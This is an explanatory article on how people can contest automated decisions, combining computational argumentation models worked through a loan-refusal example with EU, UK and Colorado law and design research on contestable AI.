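# Computational argumentation as a way to contest AI decisions

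## What are arguments, attacks and strengths, and what does it mean to contest a decision?

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents information as arguments, records which arguments attack or support others, and uses these relations to compute which conclusions to accept. Some researchers in the field propose it as a way to challenge automated decisions. The organisation using the system (the decision-maker) would base each decision on an explicit set of arguments. The person the decision concerns (the affected person) could add an argument, remove an attack or dispute a number, and the system would recompute the verdict.

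Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan because of a gap in the applicant's employment. The applicant did stop work for some months, but to do training that the employer had asked for. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) discuss a nearly identical case in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*. The applicant could respond in four different ways, by asking for an explanation, seeking recourse, lodging an appeal or contesting the decision.

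An explanation gives the applicant the reasons the bank refused the loan. It may list the factors that counted most, or it may be a counterfactual, which states what would have had to be different for the bank to decide otherwise, for example that it would have granted the loan without the career break. An explanation does not change the decision by itself, but a challenge often begins with one, because an applicant who does not know that the break was decisive has no reason to send in a training certificate. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites earlier work by Vaccaro and Karahalios on courts, credit scoring and insurance claims, in which they concluded that people must understand a decision to contest it, but that understanding is not enough.

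Recourse is advice on what people could change about themselves to get a different decision next time, such as paying off a debt before applying again. It assumes the first decision was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) illustrates the difference between recourse and contesting with a bank that wants to know whether applicants would repay a loan. Applicants who seek recourse accept that they would not have repaid and try to change both that fact and the decision, whereas those who contest maintain that they would have repaid and want only the decision changed.

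People seeking recourse and people contesting a decision need different information because their aims differ. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. Only the first counterfactual is useful for recourse, but the second gives him strong grounds to contest the decision. Similarly, the loan applicant cannot undo a past career break, but can use the fact that it decided the matter to challenge the decision. Huang and Grote add that recourse is cooperative and concerns a future decision, while contestation is adversarial and concerns a past one, so a decision-maker may have an interest in withholding the counterfactual that would support a challenge.

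The word "appeal" is harder to define because authors use it differently. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, report a narrow use in which an appeal corrects a decision based on faulty or incomplete data. They regard contestability as broader than recourse or this kind of appeal, since it also requires a way for people to challenge a decision and a process for reviewing it. In ordinary speech, an appeal is a request that someone decide again. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes the venues for a private firm as a separate internal appeal unit, with an outside tribunal, ombud or regulator above it. It treats an impartial second look as the core of contestation, so appeal and contestation overlap in practice. They differ when the applicant gets a second decision but no answer to anything they said, including about the training, because the reviewer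 just ran the same check again, found that the system worked as designed and confirmed the refusal.

To contest a decision is to challenge it on grounds that the decision-maker must consider. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) traces the word to the *litis contestatio* of Roman law, the point at which the parties called witnesses and fixed the terms of their dispute for judgment. On Sarra's reading, contesting means mounting an argued defence, which is more than voicing an opinion or asking for a human to step in, and the organisation that made the decision must provide a forum for hearing it. If the challenge succeeds, the decision-maker provides redress by changing something or making amends.

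Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence as grounds for contesting a decision, each of which should persuade decision-makers by their own standards: wrong data about the person, facts that the model left out and that would overturn the decision, and conflicting predictions from other, equally well-supported models. The training certificate is a fact left out, since the bank had the right dates but not the reason for them. Huang and Grote distinguish two thresholds that evidence may have to meet, one for starting a review and a higher one for overturning the decision, and build their own account on the lower one. The certificate would surely start a review. Whether it should overturn the refusal depends on how it bears on the bank's reason, and formal models of argument are meant to settle such questions.

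### Arguments and attacks

The basic model is thirty years old. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defines an argumentation framework as a pair: a set of arguments, and a relation that records which argument attacks which. The arguments have no inner structure, and only their place in the relation matters. For the loan, three are enough:

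- a: "grant the loan"
- b: "employment was not continuous", which attacks a
- c: "the break was training the employer asked for", which attacks b

Argument c attacks the use of b as a reason for refusal, not the dates themselves. Dung's framework has only one kind of attack, so its arrows don't show this distinction.

A semantics is a rule that determines which arguments to accept. Dung gives several, all based on defence. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks the attacker. F(S) is the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. In a finite framework, one can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly until it adds no new arguments.

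When the bank decided, the framework contained only a and b. Nothing attacks b, so b needs no defence and F(∅) = {b}. Applying F to {b} gives {b} again, because b attacks a and no argument in {b} attacks b. The grounded extension is therefore {b}, so grounded semantics rejects a and the bank refuses the loan.

Now we add c. Nothing attacks c, while a and b both have attackers, so F(∅) = {c}. Applying F again adds a, because its only attacker is b and c attacks b. Argument b stays out because nothing attacks its attacker, c. So F({c}) = {a, c}, and since applying F once more changes nothing, the grounded extension is {a, c} and the loan is granted. One argument against the bank's reason was enough to restore the claim, which Dung sums up with the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. Neither a nor b has changed, and no argument directly supports the loan.

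Grounded semantics is a cautious rule. Dung's standard illustration has two arguments about Richard Nixon, one that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker and the other that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. Each attacks the other and no third argument attacks either, so the grounded extension is empty. A more permissive semantics in the same paper, which looks for the largest sets of arguments that can defend themselves, gives two extensions, one containing each argument. The applicant would face a similar problem if the employer denied having asked for any training. The denial and c would attack each other, so every argument in the framework would have an attacker and grounded semantics would accept none. A bank that lends only on accepted claims would still refuse the loan, even though its reason for refusing had not been accepted either.

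Because arguments have no content in this model, a forged certificate has the same effect as a genuine one once c is in the framework. Someone has to check the certificate outside the framework.

### From yes or no to degrees

In Dung's framework, an unanswered attack always succeeds, however weak it is, and there is no separate relation for support. Lending decisions usually involve considerations both for and against, of differing importance, which a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) can represent. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of a QBAF as a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation that shares no pair with the attack relation, and a function that gives every argument a base score from 0 to 1. The base score is what an argument is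 worth before its attackers and supporters are considered. A gradual semantics is a fixed rule that calculates each argument's strength, also from 0 to 1, from the base scores, attacks and supports. Some versions also give each attack or support an edge weight from 0 to 1, which determines how much that link counts.

Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, introduced the gradual semantics known as DF-QuAD, to score rival options in debates about ill-defined problems. "Discontinuity-free" refers to a fault in an earlier method, whose results could jump. DF-QuAD works in two steps. The first combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of an argument's attackers into one number, and does the same separately for its supporters:

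F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ), with F = 0 when n = 0.

(This F is a function of numbers and is unrelated to Dung's F.) Two attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75, and a third attacker of the same strength raises this to 0.875, so each additional attacker adds less. A single attacker of strength 1 brings the combined attack to 1, whatever the strengths of the others. Rago, Čyras and Toni state this property for both attackers and supporters in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*.

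The second step moves the argument's base score v₀ up or down by the gap between the combined attack vₐ and the combined support vₛ:

- if vₐ = vₛ, strength = v₀
- if vₐ > vₛ, strength = v₀ − v₀ × (vₐ − vₛ)
- if vₛ > vₐ, strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (vₛ − vₐ)

Attack thus lowers an argument's strength by a fraction of the distance to 0, and support raises it by a fraction of the distance to 1. The calculation starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, whose strength equals their base score, and proceeds from there to the claim.

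Here is the loan as a QBAF, as the bank has it before the applicant replies, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| Argument | Role | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| "grant the loan" | claim | 0.5 |
| "employment was not continuous" | attacks the claim | 0.8 |
| "income covers repayments" | supports the claim | 0.6 |

No argument attacks or supports the attacker or the supporter, so they keep strengths of 0.8 and 0.6. The claim has only one argument on each side, so vₐ = 0.8 and vₛ = 0.6. Attack exceeds support by 0.2, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The bank grants a loan only if the claim's strength is above 0.5, so it refuses. The applicant's argument about the training would be added to this graph as an attack on the attacker.

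The cut-off is also a choice. Freedman and colleagues, who use DF-QuAD to judge whether factual claims are true, set it at 0.5 too, and say they neither tested nor tuned that value. If the claim's base score is 0.5, the loan goes through exactly when combined support exceeds combined attack. Any other base score gives the claim an advantage or a handicap from the start. With a base score of 0.7, for instance, the same two arguments would give the claim a final strength of 0.56, enough for a loan.

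DF-QuAD is one of several semantics. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) presents it alongside quadratic energy semantics, which adds up the strengths of the supporters, subtracts those of the attackers and passes the result through a function that damps small differences. For the loan, the sum is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and the damped value is 0.04 / 1.04, or about 0.04. The claim ends at about 0.48, so the loan is still refused, but by a much smaller margin than under DF-QuAD.

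A third rule, from *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026), uses a logistic function to score arguments about equipment records. Under this rule, an argument with no attackers or supporters ends between 0.50 and 0.73 instead of keeping its base score. Applied to the loan graph with the paper's coefficient of 0.3 for every attack and support, the rule gives the claim a score of about 0.62, on the granting side of the bank's cut-off. Akhtar and Freeman rank competing candidates against one another and use no cut-off, so this result is not an objection to their use of the rule. But a cut-off makes sense only with the semantics it was made for, and a bank that changed one and kept the other could reverse decisions without changing any argument.

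### Where the numbers come from

None of these semantics determines the base scores. Akhtar and Freeman explain that the framework fixes only the range of a base score, and an assessor must assign its value before anyone can compute a strength. The 0.8 against the applicant is therefore an input that someone must take responsibility for.

Experts could set each argument's strength. A bank's credit officers might agree on how much a gap in employment should count, or rate arguments one by one, though Freedman and colleagues note that human ratings are expensive to collect and that raters would probably often disagree about a single argument. The strength could also come from data, such as a bank's records of how borrowers with similar gaps have repaid. In some frameworks it comes from votes for and against each argument. Freedman and colleagues have a language model write the arguments and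 then ask a model to score them, with no special training for the task. They judge the scores by whether the final verdicts on factual claims are correct, which is a reasonable test where the right answer is known. The test is much weaker for the loan, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that the scores can be arbitrary. In the software they describe, the AI agent that writes an argument also assigns its base score, and any argument that a human reviewer adds starts at 0.85 regardless of its content. They made up the scores in their worked warranty example to illustrate the method. For real use, they suggest a written rubric for judging how direct and specific the evidence is, a record of who applied it and why, and independent checks on whether different assessors reach the same scores. They also warn against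 reading strengths as calibrated probabilities. The applicant's 0.4 means only that the claim fell below the bank's threshold on these scores and under this rule, not that the chance of repayment is 40 per cent.

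## What does the law require when someone contests an automated decision?

If the bank that refused the loan is in the European Union and nobody on its staff looked at the application, the refusal falls under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions and gives people a right to contest them. In the regulation, the affected person is the "data subject" and the decision-maker is the "controller".

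### Article 22 and its safeguards

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has final authority on what Article 22 means. Its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, sets out three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them to a similar degree. Recital 71 in the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the loan is a standard case.

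When all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The CJEU calls this a prohibition in principle, which means a bank can break it even if no applicant objects. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

Article 22(3) requires a bank that relies on the contract or consent exception to protect the applicant with suitable measures. At a minimum, the applicant must be able to obtain human intervention from the bank, express their point of view and contest the decision.

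A bank could provide the first two and still not deal with the objection. The applicant might explain the career break in a text box that nobody reads, and an employee might intervene only by checking that the software ran correctly. The right to contest also seems to require that someone at the bank consider the objection itself, but the regulation does not define "contest". Bayamlioğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, interprets the right as a due process provision, which affects how much the decision-maker must disclose. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the human reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added. On that reading, the bank's reviewer would have to look at the training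 certificate.

Recital 71 repeats the three safeguards and adds a fourth, the right to an explanation of the decision. It also calls for sound statistical methods, correction of inaccurate data and measures against discrimination. Recitals guide the interpretation of a regulation but do not create obligations by themselves, and Article 22(3) does not contain the word "explanation", which led to a long dispute. In the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) recounts how Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied that the GDPR contained any right to an explanation. They argued that a decision-maker had to describe in advance how its system worked in general, but did not have to explain a particular decision afterwards. Other academics replied that people cannot contest a decision whose grounds they do not understand.

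Several practical matters remain open:

- **Grounds.** Article 22 contains no list of acceptable objections. It is unclear whether the applicant may argue only that the data are wrong, or also that a career break is a poor reason to refuse a loan.
- **Standard of review.** The bank might have to decide the application afresh or might only have to look for obvious errors.
- **Deadline.** Article 22 sets none. Under Article 12 a decision-maker has one month, extendable by two, to tell people what action it has taken on a request, but a short letter of rejection would arguably be enough.
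- **Remedy.** If the applicant is right, the bank might grant the loan, run the application again or just correct its records. The article does not settle which.

An applicant who cannot resolve the dispute with the bank can complain to a data protection authority, go to court and seek compensation for an infringement. The authority and the court examine whether the bank broke the regulation, and a bank can make a bad lending decision without breaking it.

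### Which organisation has to answer

Lenders often buy their assessments from another company. In the SCHUFA case, the German credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman identified in the judgment as OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

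The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Treating the score as only preparation would also have left a gap, because the agency would have had no duty to explain it, and the lender would have had that duty but generally not the information. The agency therefore needs one of the three exceptions and must provide the accompanying safeguards. The CJEU also held that a national law authorising such decisions must guarantee human intervention, a chance for the person to give their view and a right to challenge the decision, even though Article 22(3) mentions only contract and consent.

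If an outside firm computed the strength of 0.4 and the bank refused every application below 0.5, the applicant could probably contest the number with that firm as well as with the bank. It is less clear whether the applicant could do so with a firm that supplied only one base score among many. The judgment contains no threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on a score, and "almost all cases" is far above whatever that threshold may be.

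### What an explanation must let a person do

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled the dispute over explanations. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company's explanation was inadequate. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, although the company had provided nothing further.

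The central provision in the case was Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. According to the CJEU, the main purpose of this right is to let people effectively exercise their rights under Article 22(3) to express a view on the decision and contest it. They must therefore be able to understand the reasons for the decision before they object. The court found a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and what result it produced in the person's case.

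An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that the company disclose CK's data, the formula, the value given to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the surrounding twelve months, so that CK could check whether the company was telling the truth. The CJEU instead held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a sufficient explanation by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of their data the decision-maker used and how, and the decision-maker must explain this even if the system is complex. For the loan, the DF-QuAD equations and a table of base scores would therefore not be enough without a plain-language explanation of how the career break affected the result.

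The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the outcome. Such a counterfactual may help people seek recourse, but not contest the decision. A bank could tell the applicant that one more year of continuous work would have secured the loan. This would be true and easy to understand, but would give the applicant no reason to think that a training certificate might matter. If an explanation is meant to make contestation possible, the bank's choice of counterfactual should be open to scrutiny, but the court did not require this.

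Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access where it would reveal a business secret. The CJEU ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A decision-maker that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the affected person may see. Some people will therefore have to contest a decision after seeing only part of the reasoning, and rely on the authority or court that has seen the rest.

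### When a human reviewer counts

Under Article 22, a person affected by an automated decision can demand human involvement afterwards as a safeguard. If a human was meaningfully involved before the decision, it was not "solely" automated and the article does not apply. Companies therefore have a reason to point to a human reviewer, and courts have had to examine what that reviewer did.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to Metikoš, the drivers worked in London, had a union's support and wanted information about the systems that matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

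One case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and gave them no hearing. Uber replied that a risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. The court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber could give no examples of the team contacting drivers after an initial block and then deciding their cases on the basis of a conversation. The trade news site TaxiPoint adds that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear. The burden of proving a real review thus lay with Uber.

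The drivers largely won, although the court rejected one driver's request. The companies had to disclose the factors behind their decisions and the relative weight of each at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Trade secrecy did not justify withholding everything. The rulings did not settle the fraud accusations, because the cases were about access to information. A driver would still have had to use that information to contest the deactivation. Compliance was also slow. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, from Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, records penalties of €584,000 against Uber in October 2023.

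A much larger sanction followed when the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost EUR 825 million. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, the regulator found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or poor customer reviews and permanently removed some whose reviews stayed poor. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

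Metikoš criticises the Amsterdam rulings for limiting the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) to solely automated decisions. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority had granted an explanation for a decision that was not solely automated. Under the Dutch reading, a person refused by an official on a system's advice has a weaker claim to an explanation than a person refused by the system directly, even if the official nearly always follows the advice. SCHUFA reduces this difference for scores that largely determine the result, but the difference remains for systems that only assist a human.

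### Explanation without contestation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 fills part of that gap. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals, whether or not a human took the final decision. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects which the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can require clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it will probably matter mainly in cases where a human was involved.

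Imagine that a loan officer refused the application after reading the system's recommendation. Article 86 would require the bank to explain that the system had flagged the career break and that the break was the main reason for the refusal. The applicant could send in the training certificate, but nothing in Article 86 would oblige the bank to consider it, reply or decide again. Article 22(3) of the GDPR would not help either if the officer had exercised real judgment. The applicant could complain to a regulator that the bank had broken the AI Act, but that complaint would not address whether the bank was wrong about the career break.

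Article 86 is also vague about how detailed an explanation must be. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) argues that Article 86 leaves many legal questions unanswered and that GDPR case law can help answer them.

Both EU laws are being revised through the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the two halves have moved at different speeds. Negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI half on 7 May 2026. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* describes a fixed timetable for delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed postponing these rules until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council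 of the EU reached provisional agreement* notes that the new dates also cover Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May. Parliament planned to vote in June, and the Council still had to formally adopt the deal, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026).

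The GDPR half would rewrite the opening of Article 22. The Commission proposed to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may take them. A bank could also rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. The three safeguards in Article 22(3) would stay. This half was less advanced in mid-2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, is a compromise draft for member states to discuss. The campaign group Liberties objects to another change in the package, which it expects will make it harder for people to get the data companies hold about them. Someone preparing to contest a decision would notice that change before the new wording of Article 22.

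### The United Kingdom and Colorado

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed this part of it. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made this change and removed the general prohibition. Organisations may now take significant decisions by automated means if they have safeguards in place, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data. The four safeguards listed in Article 22C are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request and a way to contest the decision. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which puts the point of the Uber case into statute. The UK data protection regulator's guidance on the old Article 22 advised organisations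 to introduce simple ways for people to request human intervention or challenge a decision. The new articles are no more specific than the EU's about grounds or remedies.

Colorado shows how a right of appeal can change during lawmaking. Its 2024 law, the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, included rights to correct data and to appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. "Materially influence" is broader than "solely automated", so the law can cover a decision by a loan officer who follows a system's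 advice.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes the right as now being a right to human review, with more detail on what the review must involve. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a person can respond to an adverse decision by requesting correction of inaccurate personal data, and meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". Reconsideration goes further than Article 86, since the company must look at the decision again. But the qualification could exclude many small decisions. A company might argue that reviewing the refusal of a €10 phone contract like CK's would cost more than the contract was worth.

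Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the right there, according to EPIC's *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law*. Enforcement may start late because Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the state's AI legislation in court. LawFuel reports that enforcement is stayed until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and that xAI will file the request only after the state finishes writing the detailed rules.

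### How a contestation procedure could work

International principles are even less specific. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under these principles, developers and operators of AI systems should give people adversely affected by a system the information they need to challenge its output. As in *Dun & Bradstreet*, the explanation is meant to help people challenge the output, but the principles are not binding and do not specify who must hear the challenge.

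Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should adopt an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. They classify contestation procedures along two axes. One runs from rules, which specify the steps in detail, to standards, which set a general aim and leave the steps to the decision-maker. The other runs from rights to a procedure alone to substantive rights, which also determine what the person is entitled to. Combining the two axes gives four models, illustrated here with the loan:

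| | The bank chooses the steps | The law fixes the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Right to a procedure** | The bank must give the applicant a fair chance to object | The bank must reply in writing within 30 days, with reasons from a named reviewer |
| **Right to an outcome as well** | The bank may not refuse a loan for irrelevant reasons, and decides how to hear objections | If the applicant proves that the break was employer-requested training, the bank must disregard it and decide again within 30 days |

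Article 22(3) is closest to the top left. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, which governs disputed credit card charges, is near the bottom right. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a billing error in writing. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and, within two billing cycles, either correct the error or explain why the charge stands. It cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

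Detailed rules suit billing errors because the disputes are similar and a receipt often settles them. Lending, hiring and fraud decisions vary more, which favours a standard. But a standard leaves the procedure to the organisation whose decision is in dispute, which can lead to reviews like Uber's. A bank could also combine the two, setting fixed deadlines and requiring written reasons but leaving the grounds for objection open.

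### What the laws require

No single law contains all of the following requirements, and several apply only to solely automated decisions or to high-risk systems.

1. **Notice.** The decision-maker must tell people that it uses an automated system to make or assist decisions about them.
2. **A usable explanation.** Under the GDPR, the explanation must let the affected person understand which data the decision-maker used, how it used them and why the result followed, well enough to contest it. Article 86 of the AI Act requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.
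3. **Access and correction.** The affected person must be able to see the personal data behind the decision and have errors corrected. Colorado's new law provides for correction after an adverse decision.
4. **A hearing.** The affected person must be able to put their own point of view, which UK law calls making representations.
5. **Meaningful human review.** The reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, and the decision-maker must be able to show that a real review took place. Colorado requires review only where it is commercially reasonable.
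6. **Contestation.** EU and UK data protection law require a way to contest the decision, in addition to a hearing and human review. Article 86 of the AI Act does not.
7. **An answerable organisation.** In the EU, a company whose automated score largely determines another organisation's decision must comply with Article 22 itself.
8. **Outside scrutiny of secrets.** In the EU, a decision-maker that claims trade secrecy must submit the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the affected person may see.
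9. **Sound methods.** Recital 71 of the GDPR calls for appropriate statistical procedures and for measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination.
10. **A timely response.** Under the GDPR, the decision-maker normally has one month to tell the affected person what action it has taken on a request.

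## What do people need in order to contest a decision?

A bank that wants to comply with these laws still has to work out how to build its system. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) points out that neither the GDPR nor the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, translates its provisions into system requirements. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have tried to supply the missing detail by developing design principles and studying people who might have to contest a decision.

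A right of appeal does little for people who cannot find out how to use it or do not trust it. Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about their experience of content moderation. Lyons and colleagues report that some platforms had no review process, and that many of the 230 users who appealed had difficulties, such as finding no instructions or never hearing back. *Designing for Contestation* reports that, of the 245 who did not appeal, some did not know how to and others did not expect a response.

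### Building contestation into a system

One early proposal, by Hirsch and colleagues (2017), concerned a system that evaluates how well psychotherapists deliver therapy. The therapist is an expert user of the system and also the person under evaluation. Hirsch and colleagues wanted therapists to be able to correct errors and put their disagreement on record, especially if someone might use the output "as a blunt assessment tool". Lyons and colleagues summarise their advice as four strategies:

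- test the model to improve its accuracy
- make its output legible, with explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace each result
- train the users
- keep monitoring the system for systemic problems

A loan applicant is in a weaker position than the therapist, with no training in the system and usually only one encounter with it.

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, extended the idea to anyone whom an automated decision affects. Almada argues for contestability by design, which makes the means of contesting a decision a requirement at every stage of a system's life, from design onwards. At a minimum, users and third parties must be able to get a human to intervene in a decision. Almada also wants a representative sample of affected people to take part in the design, so they can point out problems before the system harms anyone. At the bank, people with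 interrupted careers could have explained before the launch that employment gaps have many causes. Human reviewers may be biased too, so Almada recommends comparing their results with those of the automated procedure.

Organisations that might have to run such procedures mostly thought of contestation as a review after the decision, much like the review of a human decision. In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on ethical principles for AI, one of which called for an efficient process for challenging the use or output of an algorithm. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed contestation or redress. Most described a review after the decision, either within the organisation or by an outside body such as an ombudsman or court. Only a few considered building contestation into the system.

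Many submissions called for enforceable rights, a clear and affordable process, and redress such as a new decision or compensation. None described in detail how a person would lodge a challenge. The submissions disagreed about human review. One claimed that everyone has a right to have a person make the final decision, while National Australia Bank warned that a human who remakes a decision may introduce bias and may not reach a reproducible result. Most submissions came from academia and the private sector, so they are better evidence of what institutions expect than of what affected people need.

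*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) identifies five features that a contestable system should have, based on a review of research from 2016 to 2021. The table applies them to the loan.

| Feature | Main users | What it could mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers | A second, independent system checks each refusal and sends disagreements to a person |
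| Interactive control | Staff, sometimes applicants | A loan officer can override the result, or the applicant can add the reason for the career break |
| Explanations | Applicants | The bank says that the break was decisive and how to challenge the refusal |
| Requests for human review | Applicants and their representatives | Someone who can change the decision considers the training certificate |
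| Tools for scrutiny | Applicants and outside groups | A consumer group can examine performance figures and documents on how the bank built the system |

They add six practices for the organisation: anticipating harm before development starts, debating design choices with the people they affect, testing during development, monitoring after launch, educating users and submitting to outside oversight. One of their more practical recommendations is to log the model's state, inputs and decision rules for each result. Without this record, a reviewer who receives the certificate three months later may be unable to work out why the system refused the loan.

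The framework is a synthesis of proposals, and Alfrink and colleagues present it as a starting point for testing. In the doctoral dissertation *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Delft University of Technology), Yurrita Semperena (2025) objects that such frameworks rest on theory and give little insight into which elements affected people need.

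### Explanation and justification

An accurate explanation of a decision can still give the applicant no grounds for contesting it. Henin and Le Métayer, whose work Alfrink and colleagues draw on, therefore ask for a justification as well. An explanation describes how the system reached its decision, while a justification gives reasons for thinking the decision is good by a norm outside the system, such as a lending policy or a law against discrimination.

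The bank might explain the refusal by saying that the career break pushed the applicant's score below the cut-off. To justify the refusal, it would have to add something like "borrowers with gaps in employment miss more repayments, and our lending policy lets us take that into account". The applicant could dispute this reason, for example by arguing that the pattern comes from people who lost their jobs and does not apply to people in training. If the bank did not have to appeal to an outside norm, it could defend the refusal just by showing that the system treats every applicant with a gap the same way.

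*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that people contesting a decision need to know its rationale as well as how the system works. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further, arguing that an algorithm's ability to show why its decision is correct helps contestability more than opening its inner workings to scrutiny.

But the bank would be writing its own justification, and could word it to discourage a challenge. Lyons and colleagues see the same risk in explanations. The applicant needs both a justification and an explanation, because the reason the bank gives may not be the one the system acted on. Leofante and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's true reasoning. With a faithful explanation, the applicant could check the bank's justification against what the system did.

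### Studies with users

The evidence is mixed on whether a chance to appeal makes a decision feel fairer. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on social media moderation that compared different forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeal designs made participants see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

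In their appeals, many participants objected to the decision itself, but others objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation or the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who can only restore or remove a post cannot do much about these broader objections, which may be one reason the appeals did not help.

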